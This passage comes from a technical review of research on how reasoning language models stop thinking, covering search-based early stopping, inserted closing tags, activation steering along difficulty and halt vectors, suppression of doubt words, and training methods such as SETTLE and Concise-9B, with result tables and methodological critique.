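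But this confidence also appears in the next-token probabilities used in ordinary sampling. All candidates that extend the same trace share the same earlier tokens, so $\Phi$ ranks them in the same order as their next-token probabilities. If the tag ranks first by $\Phi$, it is also the most likely next token, and a model that always took the most likely token would have stopped there too. The search led the model to a different text with an obvious ending, and did not uncover a stopping signal in the original text that was unavailable to ordinary sampling.

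The acceptance rule probably accounts for much of the shortening. Beam search, a standard method, also keeps the most likely traces, but it ranks finished traces against unfinished ones and may discard the finished ones. On Qwen3-8B, beam search responses averaged 4,655 tokens, slightly more than the 4,526 from ordinary sampling. The search by Huang and colleagues, which accepts a finished trace immediately, averaged 2,946. The score still matters for accuracy, since the search by last token did poorly.

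The full method, SAGE, samples whole reasoning steps instead of adding single tokens. With four traces, it samples eight next steps for each and finishes when one of the 32 ends in a closing tag. It was as accurate as the token-by-token search, with traces of about the same length. But drawing 32 samples also makes it more likely that the search will find a place to stop. If each sampled step independently had a 5% chance of ending the thinking, the search would find an ending 81% of the time ($1-0.95^{32}$), compared with 5% for a single trace.

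A search that favours early endings would shorten traces even in a model with no internal signal for when to stop, and it could do so without losing accuracy. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that choosing the shortest of several QwQ-32B responses gave slightly higher accuracy than choosing one at random, with 31% fewer tokens. Comparing SAGE with the shortest of several independent samples would therefore test their claim better than comparing it with a single sample. Their results do show that the models assign reasonably high probability to short, correct traces that sampling often misses.

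#### Training on the shorter traces

Huang and colleagues also used SAGE in training to change where a model stops on its own. They started from GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times and training makes the better-than-average responses more likely. In their variant, two of the eight responses to each question came from SAGE and the other six from ordinary sampling. The reward depended on whether the answer was right. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, using ordinary sampling after training.

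| | MATH-500 accuracy | Response tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | Response tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 94.4% | 5,640 | 67.3% | 18,342 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 93.6% | 4,470 | 66.6% | 13,981 |
| GRPO with SAGE | 95.0% | 3,015 | 66.6% | 10,052 |

Ordinary GRPO also shortened the responses, probably because training limited the question and response together to 9,216 tokens, so a response that ran longer could not finish and earn the reward. Adding SAGE shortened them much further with little or no loss of accuracy. It lengthened training for a smaller model from 27 to 30 hours.

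Where a model stops therefore depends partly on learned behavior that training can change, even when the reward has no term for length. The result doesn't show that the model could already identify when to stop, since the training gave it new examples of stopping early.

### When the tag comes from outside

Early-exit methods insert the closing tag on the assumption that it ends the thinking. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi et al., 2026) tested this assumption with two such methods on four models. DEER makes the model give a trial answer at each "Wait" and exits if the model is confident in it. DynaSoR prompts the model for an answer at fixed intervals and exits when the answers agree. The study counted how often the model wrote a second closing tag after the inserted one, as NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2 did under short budgets.

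| Model | Second tag after DEER | Second tag after DynaSoR |
|---|---|---|
| R1-trained Qwen, 1.5B | 2% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1% | 3% |
| R1-trained Qwen, 14B | 16% | 28% |
| QwQ-32B | 34% | 23% |

These are averages over five mathematics and science tests. With full thinking, the models nearly always wrote the closing tag themselves and never wrote a second one. The two 14-billion-parameter models differ greatly, so size can't be the main cause. Koh and colleagues suspect the training method.

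The text between the closing tag that DEER inserts and the second closing tag looks like a continuation of the thinking. For the R1-trained 14-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME, this text had a median of 4,674 tokens and 22 uses of "Wait", while the text after the second tag had a median of 463 tokens and no "Wait". Across tests, the text between the tags tended to be longer when the early exit had cut off more thinking (a correlation of 0.67). The model apparently did some of the reasoning after the inserted tag that it would otherwise have done before it.

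A longer answer can cancel most of the reduction in thinking tokens. For the same model, DynaSoR cut the average thinking phase by 45%, from 4,156 to 2,284 tokens. But the answer grew from 547 to 1,761 tokens, so the whole response was only 14% shorter.

#### Raising attention to the tag

Koh and colleagues suspected that the later tokens paid too little attention to the inserted tag. At each layer, an attention head scores every earlier token and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The researchers added a constant $\alpha$ to the inserted tag's score in every head while the model wrote its answer. If the tag's weight was $a$, it becomes

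$$\frac{a\,e^{\alpha}}{1-a+a\,e^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 4$, an attention weight of 1% rises to about 36%. In the R1-trained 14-billion-parameter model, raising attention to the closing tag this way reduced second closing tags after DEER from 16% to 4% of responses and nearly halved answer length. Raising attention to the opening tag, or to the token ten places before the closing tag, had no clear similar effect, so the result depended on the closing tag itself. The method worked less well on QwQ-32B, where second tags fell only from 34% to 28%. That model wrote another closing tag in 60% of responses even when the software skipped the thinking phase, which suggests that it learned to do this in training.

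Simpler changes to the text worked about as well. For the 14-billion-parameter model, inserting the closing tag twice reduced the rate at which the model wrote another one itself to 4%. Adding a phrase announcing the answer just before the tag reduced the rate to 0.1%, with slightly higher accuracy than DEER alone. This fits the splicing test in *The Termination Circuit*, where the tag followed naturally from an answer sentence. Koh and colleagues also found that uninterrupted traces often had a boxed answer just before the closing tag, whereas DEER and DynaSoR usually insert the tag before the model has written a boxed answer.

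Forbidding the model to write a second tag did not make it stop reasoning. Its answers grew from 1,252 to 2,189 tokens, and accuracy fell from 73% to 69%. But the continued reasoning was often useful. In the 99 MATH-500 responses where the model had written a second tag after DEER, raising attention to the first tag cut most of that reasoning short, and accuracy fell from 92% to 80%.

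## Changing the length of thinking by steering and training

Researchers use steering to test whether the signals that predict the length of thinking also control it. They add a vector to the model's activations during generation and see whether this shortens or lengthens the thinking.

### Steering along the difficulty direction

Sheng and colleagues steered with their four difficulty vectors, the differences between the average activations for harder and for the easiest MATH questions. These vectors had cosine similarities of about 0.99, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The researchers averaged the four into a single vector $r_\ell$ for layer $\ell$ and changed the activations to

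$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \lambda r_\ell$$

A positive $\lambda$ makes the activations look more like those for a hard question. $\lambda$ ranged from −0.2 to 0.2, and steering was applied at every layer and every token. Because the residual stream carries each layer's addition forward, even these small strengths may add up to more than the whole difference between hard and easy questions by the last layer.

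On mathematics problems, negative steering shortened the thinking and positive steering lengthened it, while the answer after the closing tag stayed about the same length. The table shows the number of thinking tokens, with accuracy in brackets, on GPQA-Diamond science questions.

| Model | $\lambda = -0.2$ | No steering | $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-trained Qwen, 7B | 1,022 (6%) | 6,998 (34%) | 8,380 (40%) |
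| R1-trained Qwen, 14B | 886 (15%) | 6,366 (51%) | 5,137 (50%) |
| R1-trained Qwen, 32B | 266 (17%) | 5,881 (56%) | 7,274 (54%) |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 (48%) | 8,088 (61%) | 9,863 (56%) |

Strong negative steering shortened the thinking and must also have left many responses without a usable answer, because accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The 14-billion-parameter model is an exception to the pattern, since steering in either direction shortened its thinking.

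Moderate positive steering raised accuracy slightly on most mathematics tests. The largest gain was on the 2024 AIME, where the 14-billion-parameter model went from 61% to 67%, or 14 more correct responses out of 240. Stronger steering did not raise accuracy further and sometimes lowered it, so part of this gain may come from picking the strength that scored best.

One example suggests that steering changes the reasoning as well as the stopping point. The 32-billion-parameter model was asked for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... − 100. Without steering, it paired the terms, got −50, and confirmed the answer by two other methods, using 2,253 tokens. With steering, it paired the terms, multiplied 50 by −1 and stopped. The two traces differed from the first sentence. The unsteered one began with "Okay, so I have this problem", while the steered one went straight to the pattern in the signs. The vector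 may push the model towards a terse style in which it does less checking.

#### Is the closing tag's logit the cause?

Negative steering raised the closing tag's logit and positive steering lowered it, and both changed it much more than they changed the logits of randomly chosen tokens. Sheng and colleagues then multiplied the closing tag's logit by a constant to test whether changing it alone would have the same effect as steering. Doubling it changed the length of thinking by less than 4% in four of five models. In the fifth, thinking became much shorter, but the answers grew to almost 6,000 tokens and accuracy fell from 92% to 56%. Multiplying it by 0.8 left every model with almost no correct answers, usually after very long thinking. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the model's planning causes the change in the logit, not the reverse.

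The test can't support that conclusion, because logits have no natural zero. Adding 30 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes the effect of doubling one of them. The results also fit a simpler account, in which the tag's logit stays far below the leading token's until the model concludes. Suppose the tag's logit is 5 in the middle of a calculation and the leading token's is 25. Doubling the tag's logit to 10 makes no practical difference. At the true end of thinking, where the tag's logit might be 25 and the next highest 22, multiplying the tag's by 0.8 lowers it to 20 and the model keeps thinking. Adding a constant to the tag's logit would be a better test.

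### Steering along a length probe

Merzouk and colleagues steered with the weights of their probe, which predicts how many tokens remain in a response. They took the probe's weights for one layer, scaled that vector to length 1, multiplied it by a strength $\alpha$ and added it to the layer's activations at every token. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions at each strength.

At layer 24, the typical response grew from 0.65 to 1.21 times its normal length as $\alpha$ rose from −8 to 8. The unsteered model still assigned the text fairly high probability, and at most 2.1% of responses hit the 1,024-token cap.

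Two earlier layers did not show this pattern. At layer 8, strengths of −4 and +4 both shortened responses, to 0.60 and 0.83 times their normal length respectively. At layer 16, a strength of +4 made 67% of responses reach the cap. The researchers chose layer 24 and its range after seeing these results.

Merzouk and colleagues did not compare their results with steering along a random direction, so the effect may not be specific to the probe's direction. The results at layer 8 show that a push can change the length of thinking just by disturbing the model. At layer 24, opposite pushes had opposite effects, which is harder to explain by disturbance alone. The researchers also did not measure accuracy, and they point out that steering along a direction can control a model even if the model doesn't use that direction when left alone. To test whether it does, they would have to remove the natural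 activity along the direction and see whether the model still stopped normally.

### The halt vector

In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) used a direction based on a trace's progress instead of the question's difficulty. For each correct trace from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces, they found the point after which the model's probability for the first token of the right answer stayed at or above 0.9. They subtracted the average activation before that point from the average after it, then averaged these differences over 457 traces. Because each difference comes from a single trace, the difficulty of the question cancels out.

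Steering along this halt vector at layer 18 had a strong effect on 64 problems. The steering strength is a percentage of the average size of the activations.

| Strength | Median thinking tokens | Thinking ended before the cap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,746 | 80% | 72% |
| 10 | 3,256 | 83% | 56% |
| 25 | 18 | 89% | 12% |

The correlation between steering strength and length was −0.82. Jayabahu and Adeleke also steered along a "value axis", a direction built from a guessing game that other researchers had linked to a model's confidence. They ran this comparison at layer 6, where the correlation with length was 0.09 for the value axis and −0.60 for the halt vector.

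They acknowledge that the halt vector's effect is unsurprising. The vector separates late positions from early ones, so steering along it makes the model behave as it does at the end of a trace, whether or not it has worked out the answer. The fall in accuracy fits this explanation.

### Why one direction may not trigger a stop

The termination-circuit experiments on Qwen3-1.7B had what looks like the opposite result. None of the steering directions constructed could make the model stop at an ordinary sentence boundary in the middle of a trace. The best one recovered only about 20% of the effect of patching in the full internal state from the true stopping point. Steering could make the model stop when it was already close to stopping, for example just after it had stated an answer.

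These results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. The circuit experiment tested whether a push made the closing tag the most likely token at one position. The other experiments pushed at every token and measured the average length. Suppose that in the middle of a calculation the tag is 15 logits behind the leading token. Suppose also that patching closes the whole gap, while the best direction closes 20% of it, or 3 logits. The best direction then leaves the tag 12 logits behind, but at a temperature of 1 it multiplies the odds of stopping by $e^3$, or about 20.

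| | Stopping probability without the push | With the push |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of a calculation | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 160,000 |
| Just after stating an answer | 5% | 51% |

Steering along a direction seems to have little effect in the middle of a calculation, where even 5,000 tokens would give only a 3% total chance of stopping. But once the model has an answer, the same steering cuts the average number of times it restates that answer from 20 to about two. A direction can therefore greatly change the average length of thinking without being the mechanism that triggers the end-of-thinking tag.

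The effect of the halt vector at strength 25 is harder to explain this way, because a model that stops after 18 tokens has had no time to work anything out. The steering may have overridden the normal mechanism, which the circuit's author also observed to some degree. Or it may have made the model write a concluding sentence at once, which then led to the tag in the normal way. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking what the steered traces contain just before the tag, or by steering only until the model states an answer.

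### Suppressing words of doubt

A model also stops sooner if the closing tag's rivals become less likely. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DyCon*, lower the logits of words such as "Wait" according to a running forecast of how much thinking remains. They collected traces on 600 MATH problems and fitted a linear predictor to the activations at each paragraph break. If $r$ is the number of thinking tokens left, the predictor's target is

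$$d = \frac{\ln(1+r) - \text{min}}{\text{max} - \text{min}}$$

where min and max are the lowest and highest values of $\ln(1+r)$ in the training data. The logarithm keeps a few very long traces from dominating the fit. The researchers call $d$ difficulty, but it is remaining length on a compressed scale. If $r$ ranged from 0 to 16,000, a $d$ of 0.5 would mean that only about 125 tokens remained.

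During generation, the method measures the margin $m$ by which the logit of each word of doubt exceeds the average logit across the vocabulary. It then subtracts $(1-\hat d)\,m$ from that word's logit if the forecast $\hat d$ is below a threshold, and $(1-\hat d)\sqrt{m}$ if it is above. If "Wait" has a margin of 20, a forecast of 0.3, which is below the threshold, lowers its logit by 14 and practically bans the word. A forecast of 0.8, which is above the threshold, lowers it by only 0.9. The method never inserts the closing tag.

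The table gives accuracy, then average tokens, for the R1-trained 7-billion-parameter model. In the last row, a constant replaces the forecast.

| | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 92.0%, 3,955 | 50.0%, 13,008 |
| DyCon | 92.0%, 3,216 | 53.3%, 10,906 |
| Constant suppression | 88.4%, 2,735 | 33.3%, 7,738 |

Across four models, DyCon cut token use on mathematics tests by 4% to 41% with little or no loss of accuracy. It also saved tokens on science, code and general-knowledge questions, although its predictor was trained only on mathematics. A gain of 3.3 points on the AIME means one more problem solved.

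Constant suppression did worse than suppression timed by the forecast, but it also cut far more tokens, so it may have lost accuracy because it suppressed doubt too strongly overall. Weakening the constant version until both used the same number of tokens would show how much the timing matters.

DyCon shows that a length forecast is good enough to guide control from outside the model. It doesn't show that the model itself uses such a forecast, because software connects the forecast to the words the model writes. The forecast also becomes less accurate when the software succeeds in suppressing doubt. The predictor learned from traces without this suppression, so it overestimates how much thinking remains.

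### Training a push into the weights

Steering requires extra software at every token, so Jayabahu and Adeleke trained their model to produce the halt vector's effect by itself. They froze the layers after layer 18 and added small trainable matrices to the attention parts of the earlier ones. For 24 problems, they found the earliest point at which the model gave the right answer when forced to answer. They then trained the model so that its layer-18 activations after that point matched its usual activations plus the halt vector.

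On five test sets, this training shortened thinking by 20% to 24% and changed accuracy by between −2.0 and +2.7 points. Thinking shortened more on problems where more of the original thinking came after the right answer was available, with a correlation of 0.70. The experiment also included a random-direction control, which the other steering experiments lack. On problems from the AMC, a set of American mathematics competitions, training with a random vector of the same size made thinking 3% longer, while training with the halt vector made it 24% shorter.

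Jayabahu and Adeleke had no success with a more obvious objective, which trained the model only to raise its activations' score along the halt vector. The score rose, but in the most extreme case thinking became 43% longer and accuracy fell to 57%. The rest of the activations also changed more than they did under the successful method. So a high score along the halt vector isn't enough to cause stopping, which fits the circuit author's view that the trigger is a pattern across many dimensions.

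### Training the closing tag directly

Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *SETTLE*, trained the stopping probability itself. They collected 1,000 traces on 50 mathematics problems and cut each one at up to 40 places, mostly paragraph breaks. At each cut, they forced the model to answer to see whether its answer had settled. In one trace about a pie chart, the model first gave the correct angle of 107° at token 1,235, later changed to 106°, then returned to 107° and settled on it at token 1,573. They labelled every cut from the settling point onward "stop" ($y = 1$) and every earlier one "continue" ($y = 0$). They used the same labels when the model settled on a wrong answer, because the rest of the trace did not correct it.

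If $p$ is the stopping probability at a cut, training minimises

$$-\sum_{\text{cuts}}\bigl[w\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\bigr] + \lambda\sum_{\text{other tokens}}\text{KL}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The first sum changes the point at which the model stops thinking, and the second keeps everything else the same.

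The weight $w$ sets how cautious the model should be. If the answer has settled at a fraction $q$ of the cuts that look alike to the model, the best stopping probability for them is

$$p = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

With $w = 0.1$, the model should stop 9% of the time when the chance that the answer has settled is 50%, 47% of the time when it is 90%, and 91% of the time when it is 99%. The model usually has several opportunities to stop after the answer settles, so it doesn't need to take every one.

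The table compares results for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500. Responses that did not finish within 16,384 tokens count as wrong.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.9% | 4,829 |
| Settle, $w = 0.10$ | 94.4% | 2,904 |
| Settle, $w = 0.25$ | 93.6% | 2,355 |
| Settle, $w = 0.25$, without the KL term | 0.03% | 6,289 |
| Imitating traces cut where the answer settled | 87.5% | 2,345 |
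| Separate stopping network, original model frozen | 90.5% | 4,038 |

Settle's small gain at $w = 0.10$ comes from finishing more often. When the software forced an answer from unfinished responses, the original model scored 95.2% and Settle 94.7%. Imitation used the same traces and labels but was 6 points less accurate than Settle at equal length. It teaches the model to copy every token of a shortened trace, whereas Settle teaches only the decision to stop. Without the KL term, the model repeated the closing tag or never gave an answer.

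Settle's token savings carried over to other tests better than its accuracy did. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, it used 36% fewer tokens and accuracy rose by 3.8 points. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, it used 49% fewer tokens but accuracy fell by 3.7 points, so the same level of caution was not enough there.

#### Did only the stopping rule change?

Brown and colleagues compared the stopping probabilities of the original and trained models on the same prefixes, all written by the original model. They tested how well these probabilities predicted that the current answer was right and would stay right. Among prefixes of identical length, the AUC was 0.51 for the original model and 0.81 for the trained one. Better reasoning can't explain the improvement, because the text was the same. At a typical paragraph break, the original stopping probability carried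 almost no information about whether the answer was right and would stay so. Training made it depend on something the model could already work out from the text.

This is good evidence that training can change the stopping rule without first changing the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning stayed the same. The separate stopping network, which could not affect the reasoning, did much worse than Settle with the same labels. It may have been a weaker predictor, or some of Settle's advantage may come from changes in what the model writes. The KL term doesn't apply at the cuts, so training could also have changed how often the model starts its next paragraph with "Wait". Applying Settle's stopping decisions to traces written by the original model would separate the effect of changes in stopping from the effect of changes in writing. Brown and colleagues note that nobody has yet intervened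 on the learned stopping score to test its causal role.

### Training on short correct traces

Lorup trained Concise-9B from Qwen3.5-9B without any labels for when to stop. Each of two rounds used about 3,000 problems:

1. The model answers each problem four times, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.
2. It also reads its four attempts and works out the answer again, twice.
3. Lorup keeps the two shortest correct attempts, plus a selection of the correct second looks.
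4. The model trains on the kept texts, learning to reproduce every token.

Second looks accounted for only 9% of the training texts. On 8,983 new problems, Concise-9B used 66% as many tokens as the original model and scored 82.0%, compared with the original's 82.2%.

Training shortened the model's thinking mainly by making it stop sooner after its answer had settled. Thinking after that point fell by 51%, which accounts for 86% of the tokens saved. Thinking before that point fell by 12%, which shows that the training also affected the reasoning.

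Concise-9B learned to reach some answers sooner. If it had only learned to stop earlier, it should do no better than the original model cut off at the same length. On 1,276 hard problems, Concise-9B got 930 right, while the original model got 866 right when cut off where Concise-9B stopped. Part of this gap arises because a model does better when it concludes naturally than when software forces an answer. Lorup estimated that part by running the original model three more times. After allowing for it, Concise-9B was still ahead by 45 problems, with a 95% interval from 17 to 73.

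This kind of training can only select among traces the model already produces. The same training saved only 1% to 4% of tokens on Olmo-3-7B-Think, whose traces were much shorter before training.

However, Concise-9B did worse than the original model on problems that need long thinking. When Lorup let unfinished traces continue to 80,000 tokens, it solved 25 fewer of the hard problems, 15 of them from mathematics competitions. The length limit on the training attempts may be partly responsible, since the model never trained on a long attempt that eventually succeeded.
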